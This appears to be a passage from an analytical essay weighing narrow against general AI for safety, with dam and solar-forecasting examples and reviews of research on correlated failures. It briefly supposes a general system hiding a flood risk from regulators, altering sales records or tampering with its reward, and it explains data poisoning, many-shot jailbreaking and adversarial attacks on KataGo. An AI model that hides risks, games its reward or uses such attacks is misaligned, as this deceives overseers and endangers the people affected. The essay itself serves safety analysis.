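There are good replies to this argument. Powerful narrow AI should also help people steer by giving them better forecasts and earlier warnings, and the argument doesn't show that the harm outweighs this benefit. People could have raised the same alarm centuries ago, when machines began to surpass human muscle. Doing well on a measure is also different from succeeding. For example, a company that aims only at revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims at growth it can sustain. If the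 systems do not resist, people can keep improving or replacing them.

The comparison with muscle is the weakest of these replies, because automated reasoning may serve measurable purposes better than ones that are hard to measure, whereas an engine serves one purpose about as well as another. The hope that people can replace bad systems later is a stronger reply, but it assumes that they will notice the problem and have time to act before the next change.

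Much of the disagreement is about how AI applies what it learns on short tasks to long ones. Developers cannot wait ten years to find out whether a decision was good, so they train AI mostly on tasks with quick results. An optimist expects AI trained this way to reason well on long tasks and also to grasp what people meant, much as a person can learn a subtle idea from spoken instructions. A pessimist replies that a system may learn to plan for 10,000 days after practising on 100, yet still pursue what people can measure instead of what they care about. Both outcomes are plausible, and only experiments can decide between them.

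A river-forecasting system will not transfer its skills to other tasks, so this dispute is mainly about broader systems. Harm from a truly narrow tool is more like the political division that a social media feed can cause as a side effect. A feed that gets better at ranking posts doesn't automatically become more divisive. People can correct such side effects if someone is looking for them and still knows how to intervene, and narrowness helps to the extent that the system will not act to prevent the correction.

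### Misuse

A person who misuses an AI system supplies the goal, makes the plan and acts on the result, so the system may need only one skill to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could use their own proposed system, Scientist AI, to design biological weapons, improve explosives or write propaganda for a particular audience, even though it would have no goals.

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that loss of control may depend on AGI, but that an expert with bad intentions needs only a model with strong biological abilities to cause harm, and many organisations are building such models. The article makes the same point about large-scale cyberattacks and radioactive "dirty bombs". Because AI has so far improved unevenly, it argues, the first society-wide risks may come from systems that are superhuman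 in one dangerous field and mediocre in all others.

Transformer gives reasoning for this but no measurements. Its examples of harm that has already begun include the collapse of translators' work and GPT-4o's extreme flattery, which may have contributed to several suicides. General language models are responsible for much of this harm, so the examples show that a single ability can do damage, but not that narrow systems have done so.

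An earlier and more direct case comes from chemistry. Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 that an AI model for discovering medicines could also propose large numbers of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. The model contained no information about war or murder, and the task required none. A predicted molecule is still a long way from a weapon, because someone has to make it and the prediction may be wrong. But the finding shows that doing only one thing does not make a system harmless.

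*Biological design tools*, AI models that help scientists design proteins and other biological molecules, raise the same difficulty. They are among the narrowest of advanced AI systems, which makes them very unlikely to seize control of anything. Yet the knowledge that makes them useful in medicine may also help someone who wants to cause disease. AlphaFold belongs to the same broad family, so a type of system that seems reassuring when the concern is takeover can still be worrying because of how people might misuse it.

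Specialisation reduces misuse in one way, because most specialised systems can work without dangerous knowledge. A river-forecasting system trained without any chemistry cannot help a poisoner. If most AI were like this, governments and companies could concentrate their safeguards on the few dangerous systems. A general assistant is also more helpful to a beginner, because it can explain a term or find a mistake, while a design tool for professionals is made for people who already know the subject. This is only a tendency, since a narrow system could be made for beginners too.

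Narrowness may also remove a safeguard. A general assistant can recognise and decline a harmful request. The tens of thousands of successful attacks in the agent competition showed that this protection is unreliable, but it stops some people. A model that scores molecules cannot detect whether its user wants to make a medicine or a poison, so its owners have to control who uses it.

A specialised AI system in the energy sector is dangerous if it can operate physical equipment. If a dam controller opens gates on command, an intruder with a stolen password can use it to do harm, even if the controller cannot write computer programs or hold a conversation.

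### A reservoir controller with an incomplete objective

A narrow system can cause an accident even when it does exactly what its makers trained it to do. Suppose a company trains a controller to run a dam and rewards it for the energy it sells, but forgets to include any measure of downstream flooding in the reward. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of mistake *goal misspecification*, where people state a goal so incompletely that a system can satisfy it in a way they did not intend.

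An example with invented but realistic numbers shows how the mistake leads to a flood. The turbines use 100 cubic metres of water a second, which matches the river's normal inflow. The reservoir is full, and the water falls 60 metres. The river below the dam can carry 250 cubic metres a second without flooding. The controller receives a forecast that in three days a storm will raise the inflow to 400 cubic metres a second for one day.

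The power from the turbines is

P = ηρgQh

where η is their efficiency (say 90%), ρ is the density of water, g is the acceleration due to gravity, Q is the flow through the turbines and h is the height of the fall. With the reservoir full, P is about 53 megawatts. Lowering the water reduces h, and with it the power.

The controller could keep the reservoir full, in which case the storm water will flow over the spillway. Or it could open the spillway immediately and release an extra 100 cubic metres a second for three days. This would lower the reservoir by about six metres and make room for the 26 million cubic metres of surplus water that the storm will bring.

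| | Keep the reservoir full | Lower it before the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Flow below the dam in the three days before | 100 m³ a second | 200 m³ a second |
| Flow below the dam during the storm | 400 m³ a second | 100 m³ a second |
| Energy generated over the four days | About 5,090 MWh | About 4,830 MWh |
| Flooding | Yes | No |

Lowering the reservoir loses about 250 megawatt-hours, or 5% of the energy. The controller's objective does not count flood damage, so it keeps the reservoir full. A better forecast or a more intelligent search for the best schedule would not change this, because both would only make it more certain that a full reservoir yields more energy to sell.

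A forum post, *what are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, describes a similar omission in design. In its example, an AI must produce a machine that outputs electricity and helium, as a fusion reactor would. If the machine's other outputs aren't checked, the AI might offer a battery and a leaking balloon. If it did design a reactor, nothing in its objective would limit how much radiation escaped.

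The omission in the reservoir controller's scoring is easy to fix once someone notices it. With a penalty equivalent to just 0.02 kilowatt-hours for every cubic metre that exceeded the capacity of the banks, lowering the reservoir would score better than keeping it full. This penalty for flooding the town is small compared with the roughly 0.15 kilowatt-hours that a cubic metre generates in the turbines.

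An engineer who hastily forbade the controller to release more than 250 cubic metres a second could make things worse. The controller could meet this limit by keeping the reservoir full, and when the storm arrived the water would rise until it was in danger of pouring over the top of the dam. Barnett and Gillen call such rules *shallow constraints*, because they are easy to state but do not reliably serve their purpose when a system searches for the best result within them. A better rule would require enough empty space in the reservoir before a storm.

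A general AI system would be more likely to notice the omission, because it would probably have learned from its training text that people live beside rivers and that dam operators try not to flood them. The narrow controller receives only levels, flows and demand, none of which represents a town, so it cannot flag a risk to one.

Noticing the flood risk may not change what the general system does. It might tell the operators and ask for a new instruction, which is what they would want. It might apply its own flood limit without telling anyone, which would save the town this time but leave the company with a controller that secretly changes its objectives. Or it might go on maximising energy because its training rewarded that, since it can know that people dislike floods without having a goal of preventing them.

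The same knowledge gives a general system more ways to go wrong. If it understood that a regulator would close the dam after a flood, it could hide the risk to protect its sales. If it understood how the company records energy sold, it might try to alter the records. Bengio and colleagues note that one leading developer has already observed a model trying, unsuccessfully, to tamper with its own reward. The narrow controller would flood the town without hiding what it was doing, and investigators could find the cause in its logs.

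Which system is safer here depends on how likely the engineers are to notice the omission. Anyone who has run a dam knows about floods, so a narrow controller with an experienced reviewer may be the better choice. A general system that flags possible problems with its objective could be valuable for catching a side effect that no reviewer would think of. The company might use such a system, without access to the gates, to review the controller's objective. It would need to test whether the system reports omissions, since a model with information about floods may still leave them out of its review.

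### Narrowness by source of harm

The kinds of harm differ in which missing ability, if any, would prevent them:

| Source of harm | Effect of making the system narrow | What narrowness leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system takes control | Helps most, if the knowledge is truly absent | Collusion, and work too varied for a narrow system |
| People gradually lose control | Helps a little, since the systems will not resist correction | Goals that nobody measures, and skills that people lose |
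| Misuse | Helps if the subject is harmless, and little or not at all if it is dangerous | One harmful skill in the hands of a capable person |
| Accident from an incomplete objective | Makes the failure easier to see, but may hurt by removing a chance of warning | Anything that the objective omits |

A narrow system may also fail on inputs unlike its training data, which can contribute to any kind of accident. For a power company, what the AI can control may matter more than whether it is narrow or general. If the controller can only recommend a schedule, and an engineer with a flood map must approve it, this protects the town from both a bad objective and an intruder who has taken over the AI. It would also slow down a general agent pursuing its own goals, though a sufficiently persuasive one might convince the engineer to approve a harmful schedule.

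## Whether narrow systems are easier to test and secure

A narrow system that could do as much damage as a general one might still be safer if people could find its faults before using it. Narrow systems are easier to test because engineers can often state in advance what such a system should do. This advantage shrinks when someone searches for inputs that make the system fail, or when a company has more systems than it can keep track of.

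### What a test needs

A test compares what a system does with what it should do, so it needs a *specification*: a statement of the inputs that the system must handle, the outputs that count as correct and the errors that people will tolerate. For a solar farm with a capacity of 50 megawatts, a specification might require a forecaster to take temperatures and satellite images of clouds and predict each hour's output for the next day. It might allow an average error of 5% of capacity, where the average error is

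E = (1/n) Σ |fᵢ − mᵢ| / C

Here fᵢ is the forecast for hour i, mᵢ is the metered output, C is the capacity and n is the number of hours. The engineers get another result every hour of daylight, or more than 4,000 a year.

Even this specification has a gap. A forecaster with an error of 4% on 355 days of the year and 40% on the other ten would pass, because its average error would be just under 5%. Those ten days might be the stormy ones, when the grid operator most needs a good forecast. The engineers could close the gap with a separate limit on the largest errors.

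A comparable specification can't be written for a general assistant, because nobody can list all its uses. Testers can check its answers to 10,000 questions, but users will ask others. Answers to many of these, such as how to word a difficult letter, can't be checked against a meter reading.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that a specification, in the strictest sense, is a program that can determine whether any other program meets the requirements. They report a conjecture that many tasks would need a specification of more than a million lines of code. For other tasks, such as moderating social media posts, people cannot agree on what is correct.

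Some of their examples of hard-to-specify tasks, such as translation and drafting emails, are quite narrow. A hydroelectric assistant that only summarised accident reports would also be hard to specify, because experienced engineers might disagree about what belongs in a good summary. Narrowing a system makes a specification possible only if the remaining task has answers that people can check.

For tasks without such answers, El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose specifying who decides and how, as a constitution does for laws. They cite WeBuildAI, software that helped a charity choose who should receive donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity all had some voting power. Each could write rules for the choice or let the software learn their preferences. A dam's owner could give farmers, anglers and the town downstream a similar vote on how to share the water.

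Engineers can sometimes go beyond testing and prove that conventional software meets its specification. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that systems that learn from data are poorly suited to this kind of proof. So although a solar forecaster is easy to test, it is hard to prove correct. It would be more practical to prove properties of the conventional software around an AI system, for example that this software never passes on a release schedule outside the dam's limits.

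### Size, data and room for attack

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that three things developers do to make AI general each help attackers: they build models with very many parameters, train them on text from all over the internet and let them accept long inputs.

The number of parameters matters for *poisoning*, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into the training data. The usual defence is to discard contributions that look unusual. Suppose that each honest contribution differs from the average by about one unit in each of *d* parameters. Its total distance from the average is then about √*d*, so a simple filter has to accept anything within that distance. An attacker can use the whole distance to push the model in one harmful direction. If a fraction *p* of the contributions is malicious, the average moves by about

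*p*√*d*

If 1% of contributions are malicious, a model with 100 parameters moves by a tenth of a unit, less than the ordinary variation, while a model with a billion parameters moves by more than 300 units. Better filters can reduce the movement, but they need more computation or stronger assumptions about what honest data look like.

Privacy is also harder to protect in larger models. The leading protection, *differential privacy*, adds random noise to every parameter at each training step, so that nobody can work out whether a particular person's data were included. More parameters mean more noise in total, which makes the model less accurate. Private or malicious material is also harder to spot in varied training data than in a table of river levels.

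Long inputs give an attacker more room to manipulate a trained model. In *many-shot jailbreaking*, for example, the attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant obeys harmful requests, and the model tends to continue the pattern. This attack can't be used on a forecasting model that accepts only 24 temperatures and a cloud image, because it has no text prompt to fill.

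The evidence for these arguments varies. For parameters and mixed data, El-Mhamdi and colleagues rely largely on mathematical results that hold only under certain assumptions about the attacker and the training method. For long inputs, they cite experiments on language models. Elsewhere they argue by analogy, pointing out that no country would give a general practitioner more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on eyes, and that *company towns*, where one firm was employer, landlord and shopkeeper, did not last. These analogies make specialisation sound sensible but are not evidence about software.

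The theorems and experiments concern size, variety of data and length of input rather than narrowness itself. These usually increase with generality, but not always. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that a system that only recommends content may have trillions of parameters. A hydroelectric assistant built on a large language model inherits all the weaknesses of that model, while a small river forecaster avoids most of them. However, the forecaster may learn from so few records that an attacker could corrupt 1% of them by falsifying only a handful.

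### Safe parts and safe plants

Computer engineers have long divided complex software into *modules*, parts with a stated job that other parts can use without knowing how they work. A team can test a module by itself, and many projects can then reuse it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short digital fingerprint. Because it does nothing else, researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades. It is now a core part of most complex software.

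A clearly defined task also makes it easier to apply least privilege. If a model only has to turn river levels into a forecast, engineers can deny it access to the internet, the file system and the keyboard. Doing the same to a general assistant would remove some of the uses people bought it for. This is the best established of the security arguments because it rests on long engineering practice.

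However, testing each module does not establish that the modules are safe together. Dobbe (2025) argues this in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, using *system safety*, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from machines, people and organisations acting together. The policy brief responds to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which counted only technical parts as belonging to an AI system. Dobbe objects that this leaves out the operators, their instructions and their training, any of which may cause or prevent an accident.

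He draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to distinguish safety from reliability. A reliable component does what its makers intended but may still cause harm. For example, facial recognition that never makes a mistake is more dangerous than an error-prone version when a government uses it to persecute a minority. An unreliable component can also be part of a safe system. Aviation uses AI weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, but flights remain safe because crews receive live measurements and know how to respond when the weather changes.

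Dividing a general AI system into modules makes each part easier to test, but it also creates more connections between parts that engineers have to test. At a dam, for example, one AI might forecast the inflow at 6:00 each morning and another might plan the day's releases at 5:30. Both could pass every test of their own specifications, and testing either one alone would not reveal that the planner always uses yesterday's forecast. This would hardly matter on most days, but it could be disastrous on the morning of a flood.

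Dobbe nevertheless thinks generality makes safety harder, because of what system-safety engineers call the *curse of flexibility*. Software has few of the physical limits that steel and concrete impose, so developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the program should or should not do. He considers large generative models the extreme case, since their makers cannot explain how they work. Companies then build products on these models, so the programmers are even further removed from the people who know the dam. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction in terms and recommends simpler models, or no AI at all, for many safety-critical settings.

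That conclusion goes further than Dobbe's argument. If safety is a property of the whole installation, engineers might make a plant safe with a general model inside it, provided that none of the model's outputs could cause an accident. But they would have to design the rest of the plant on the assumption that the model might produce anything, whereas a simpler component would leave them fewer possible outputs to guard against. Dobbe relies on the history of software failures and does not compare accident rates, so his case is a good reason for caution but does not show how much safer specialised systems are.

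### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

If a clear specification and a small range of inputs made a system secure, programs that play Go should be among the most secure. In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones, and the rules settle which moves are legal and who has won. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of the experiments, plays far better than any human.

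In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, an AI that plays Go. These attackers could run KataGo's neural network on any position, but could not see its parameters. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that chose its moves without searching ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could not change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

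They trained a new attacker against the corrected program, and it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Searching ahead helped KataGo only a little. When the original KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97% of games to this attacker. When it searched ten million positions a move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

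The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

Go players had been using KataGo since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Ordinary games had not revealed them because opponents in those games try to play well. The specification let everyone recognise the failure once it happened, but did not help them find it among roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions.

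KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attack soon stopped working, but further training produced new attacks that worked. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the first of these, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist. For the second, they built a new Go program on a *vision transformer*, a different design of neural network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness.

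| Defence | New attack | Positions the defender searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, May 2023 version | Variant of the ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 version | Variant of the ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 version | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
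| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Variant of the ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. FAR.AI, the research institute where several of the researchers worked, reports in *Beyond the Board* that the attacker's 65% win rate in the table fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions a move won 4% at 4,096. But every defended program still lost often to at least one new attack, and the attacks often took a small fraction of the computation that had gone into the program they beat.

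Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any one known attack took little computation. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But KataGo learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea, which a person can explain to a beginner.

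These experiments refute the claim that a narrow, well-specified system is secure just because it is narrow, but they do not show that general systems are more secure. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because Go systems seemed unusually easy to secure, and they expect systems with open-ended uses to be harder. Language models also fail under attack, as the public competition to attack AI agents showed.

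How far a power company can rely on a forecaster's past record depends on who or what chooses the inputs. Weather isn't chosen to exploit a forecaster's weak points, so a good record over several years is evidence of how it will perform next year. But a trader who could profit from a wrong forecast, or an intruder who could alter the cloud data, might search for those weak points. Limiting access to the forecaster would help, since the Go attackers needed to run KataGo's network many times to train their attack. It would not protect the forecaster completely, because people later used the ring attack by hand against other Go programs to which they had no such access.

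Narrow systems can also fail without an attacker when conditions change. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe tools that fit one setting so closely that they work badly in any other. They call this *hypertelia*, a term from biology for the growth of organs, such as a deer's antlers, to a size that hinders the animal. A solar forecaster trained in years without wildfires might treat thick smoke as a clear sky, because its data include clouds but no smoke. A general model's training data might include text about smoke, which could let it warn the operators, but it might also forecast less accurately on ordinary days.

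A specification can help here too, by stating the conditions in which people may rely on the forecaster. Ordinary software could then alert an engineer whenever a reading fell outside those conditions. But the engineers have to think of smoke and install a sensor for it, since software that receives only temperature and cloud cover would not raise an alert.

### The cost of checking many systems

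A company with 100 narrow systems needs 100 specifications, and has to review each one when equipment or conditions change. If it replaces the panels at a solar farm, for example, it has to retest that farm's forecaster. Someone must also be responsible for each system. Dobbe argues that this responsibility should lie with the developers and organisations that can foresee a malfunction, not with untrained users who happen to be present when it occurs.

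Someone must also decide where one system's job ends and the next one's begins. El-Mhamdi and colleagues favour specialisation but warn that this becomes harder as the tasks get smaller. Someone must also know which systems exchange data. A hundred systems form 4,950 possible pairs, although most pairs will never exchange any.

One general system needs a much deeper audit, but the company carries it out only once for all the uses. It would still have to check the system in each use, because safety depends on the setting. Let *n* be the number of uses, *c* the cost of checking one narrow system, *F* the cost of the deep audit and *d* the cost of checking the general system in one use after that audit. Leaving aside the connections, the narrow systems cost more to check if

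*nc* > *F* + *nd*

or, when *c* is greater than *d*, if

*n* > *F* / (*c* − *d*)

Suppose that the deep audit of a general system takes 2,000 working days, checking each use of it takes another 10, and checking each narrow system takes 30. With these invented figures, the two approaches take the same time at 100 uses, and narrow systems take less time if there are fewer. For a utility that uses AI for its dams and its solar farms, checking two narrow systems would take 60 days, compared with 2,020 for one general system.

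The comparison changes if the utility does not pay for the whole audit. If the developer of the general system split the cost equally among 50 customers, each would pay for 40 days of auditing, and the two approaches would cost the same for a utility with only two uses. With three or more, the general system would be cheaper to check. Reusing work can also make narrow systems cheaper to check. A company with 100 solar farms could reuse most of one specification and test only what differs from site to site.

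If the general system is so unpredictable that checking it in one use takes as long as checking a narrow system, the deep audit saves no time. Frequent updates also add to the checking. If the developer replaces the model four times a year and each version needs a new audit, the 100 uses require 12,000 days of checking a year, compared with 3,000 for narrow systems checked once a year. The utility could refuse the updates, but it would then be left with any faults they were meant to fix.

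## Whether separate systems fail separately

Checking many narrow systems is easier to justify if a fault in one leaves the others working. Keeping the systems separate does not guarantee this, because two systems with no parts in common can still fail on the same day if the same conditions are difficult for both.

Software engineers have studied this problem for decades through *N-version programming*, in which several teams each write a program for the same job, and a computer runs all the versions and follows the majority. Much of the evidence therefore comes from systems that do the same work, whereas a hydroelectric AI and a solar AI do different work. If these two AIs fail together, the result is that the dams and the solar farms go wrong at the same time, not that a vote goes wrong, but the same mathematics applies to both cases.

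### How often two systems fail together

Let a *situation* x be everything that two systems face in a given hour, such as the weather, electricity demand and the state of the computer network. Let *t*(x) be the chance that a system fails in situation x. The system's overall failure rate, *p*, is the average of *t*(x) over all situations.

If failures were independent, two such systems would fail together with probability *p*². Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this figure is usually too low. Suppose that two teams build their systems without any contact. Once the situation is fixed, knowing that one system has failed does not change the chance that the other will, so both fail with probability *t*(x)². The overall chance of a joint failure is the average of *t*² over all situations. By the definition of variance,

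Var(*t*) = mean of (*t* − *p*)² = mean of *t*² − *p*²

and therefore

chance that both fail = mean of *t*² = *p*² + Var(*t*)

Unless every situation is equally hard, the two systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though neither team copied the other.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails, and under another it has a 0.6 chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The excess comes from the variation between conditions, not from how common tails are. Likewise, even systems that rarely fail cannot fail independently if they can fail only on the same few days.

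The two systems need not find the same situations hard. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the result to programs that teams build by different methods. Each system then has its own failure chance, *t*₁(x) or *t*₂(x), and a covariance replaces the variance:

chance that both fail = *p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(*t*₁, *t*₂)

The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both systems. If situations that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the systems fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

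Suppose that a tenth of situations are hard for each system, which fails in 10% of those and in 0.1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, or 1.09%

If the two systems failed independently, both would fail in 0.0109² of situations, or 0.012%. If they find the same situations hard, both fail in 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² of situations, or 0.10%. If they never find the same situation hard, one of them is in difficulty in a fifth of situations, and both fail in 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.001², or 0.002%.

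| Hard situations | Chance that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| The same for both systems | 0.10% | 8.4 times as high |
| Unrelated | 0.012% | Equal |
| Never the same | 0.002% | About a sixth |

Each system is equally reliable in all three rows, so testing each one alone would not show which row applied. If the two systems shared half of their hard situations, the joint failure rate would be about 0.05%, so even a partial overlap matters.

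The error from assuming independence grows with the number of systems. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, each program fails on 0.02% of inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. When difficulty varies across inputs by a plausible amount, the factor is about 100, and bringing the rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs instead of five. On inputs where more than half of all programs would fail, adding programs makes a correct majority less likely.

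### What a double failure costs

A general system that runs both the dams and the solar farms can be compared with two specialists by adding up the expected losses. Let a failure in one domain cost 1 and a failure in both at once cost *D*, and let *J* be the chance that both specialists fail together. Exactly one specialist fails with probability 2(*p* − *J*), so the expected loss in each situation is

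2(*p* − *J*) + *DJ* = 2*p* + (*D* − 2)*J*

Suppose that the general system is as reliable as each specialist, but that every failure affects both domains. Its expected loss is *Dp*.

| | Double failure costs 2 | Double failure costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One general system | 0.022 | 1.09 |
| Two specialists, same hard situations | 0.022 | 0.12 |
| Two specialists, unrelated hard situations | 0.022 | 0.033 |
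| Two specialists, different hard situations | 0.022 | 0.024 |

Dividing the work between separate systems reduces the expected harm when a double failure is far worse than two single ones. This might happen if solar farms could cover for a lost dam and dams for a lost solar farm, but nothing could cover for losing both. If a double failure is only twice as bad as a single one, dividing the work makes no difference to the expected harm.

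In the last column, using two systems reduces the loss by a factor of nine even if the same situations are hard for both. To match them, the general system would have to fail in 0.12% of situations instead of 1.09%. This is a strong argument for division, but it depends on two assumptions.

One assumption is that every failure of the general system affects both domains. But a general system might misjudge a river and still manage the solar farms well. If only a tenth of its failures in each domain coincided with a failure in the other, its expected loss would be about 0.13, almost the same as for the two specialists that find the same situations hard.

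The other assumption is that the specialists fail randomly and independently in hard situations. Each handles 90% of these situations, so they are unlikely to fail together. Suppose instead that both fail in the same 1.09% of all situations and work in the rest. Each has the same failure rate as before, but they now always fail together, so the expected loss is 1.09, as for the general system. Two systems built on one AI model could come close to this if the model had a fixed blind spot that mattered in both jobs.

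### What the calculation leaves out

In the formulas, the systems fail independently once the situation is fixed. A shared component breaks that assumption. If both specialists need the same login service, and it is down 0.1% of the time, the outages add about 0.1 to the expected loss when a double failure counts as a loss of 100. That would nearly double the expected loss for specialists with the same hard situations and multiply it by about five for specialists with different ones. The formulas also exclude cases where one system's failure causes the other's, for example through the electricity grid, and cases where the systems cooperate deliberately.

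Eckhardt and Lee assume that situations arrive at random from a fixed mix. In reality, difficult situations cluster in time, as when a drought lasts for months, and the mix changes with the climate. Their result is also an average over all the systems that different teams might build, so a particular pair may do much better or much worse.

An intruder chooses situations deliberately. In the example, an intruder who could create a situation that was hard for both systems would have a 1% chance of making both fail at once. If no situation was hard for both, the intruder's best chance would be 0.01%. Different weaknesses therefore make a simultaneous failure harder to cause, but they do not make either system secure, because the intruder could still attack the two systems one after the other.

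### Programs written by separate people and separate AIs

Knight and Leveson (1986) ran the classic test of whether separately written programs fail separately, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote programs from a single specification for part of an imaginary missile defence system. Each program had to read radar points, apply 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all of them on one million random inputs and compared their results with a well-tested reference program's.

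Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs if their failures had been independent. They failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

Knight and Leveson thought the programs shared faults because some parts of the problem were simply hard. A common teacher could not explain the faults, since programs from both universities shared them, and earlier use had already cleared the specification of ambiguities. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form and checking whether it is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. One of these programs failed on 231 inputs, including all 37 on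 which another of them failed.

But the same misunderstanding did not always make programs fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. This fault made each of their programs fail dozens of times or more, but it made programs fail together on only eight inputs.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend beyond this one small program and did not show that N-version programming is useless. In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent joint failures.

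In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that write software, giving each the same specification. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Of those 48, 27 made no errors on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

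Changing the tool or the programming language did not reliably produce different failures. The researchers compared pairs of programs for which they could calculate a correlation between failures. Of the 158 pairs from different agent tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 34 of the 52 pairs from the same tool. Many of the programs made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them.

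Combining programs still helped. In simulated majority votes across every possible group of three, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, and the highest number fell from 10,469 to 419. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which produced more than half of all the failures. Outvoting a bad program does not protect against mistakes that most of the programs share.

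The pattern also appears outside missile defence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an experiment on 224 programming problems with twelve language models and five programming languages. Using different models made the failures more varied, but the programs still failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

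All of these programs had the same job, so a situation that was hard for one was likely to be hard for the others. A river forecaster and a cloud forecaster have less in common, so their joint failures should be rarer than these experiments suggest, although none of the experiments measured how much rarer. A disadvantage of dividing AI by domain is that operators cannot check one system's output against another's. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 control system that ran two programs for the same job and disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Operators cannot compare a release schedule with a solar forecast in this way.

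### Whether language models share mistakes

In an *algorithmic monoculture*, many organisations use the same or very similar models, so the same cases go wrong at all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar language models are by taking multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly and counting how often they chose the same wrong answer.

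Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% of the time. In a second collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten possible answers, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, each will fail less often, but a larger share of the remaining failures may be shared with other models.

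This matters for division by function, where one AI may check another's work. A faulty plan gets through if the planner makes a mistake and the checker misses it, so the formula for joint failure applies. Kim and colleagues used leading models to mark other models' answers. The markers overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. The effect was often larger when the two models came from the same company.

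Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, to estimate probabilities for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. Spiro compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models are now old, and the measure can make models look more alike than they are. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each error would depend only on the outcome.

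### The choice of baseline

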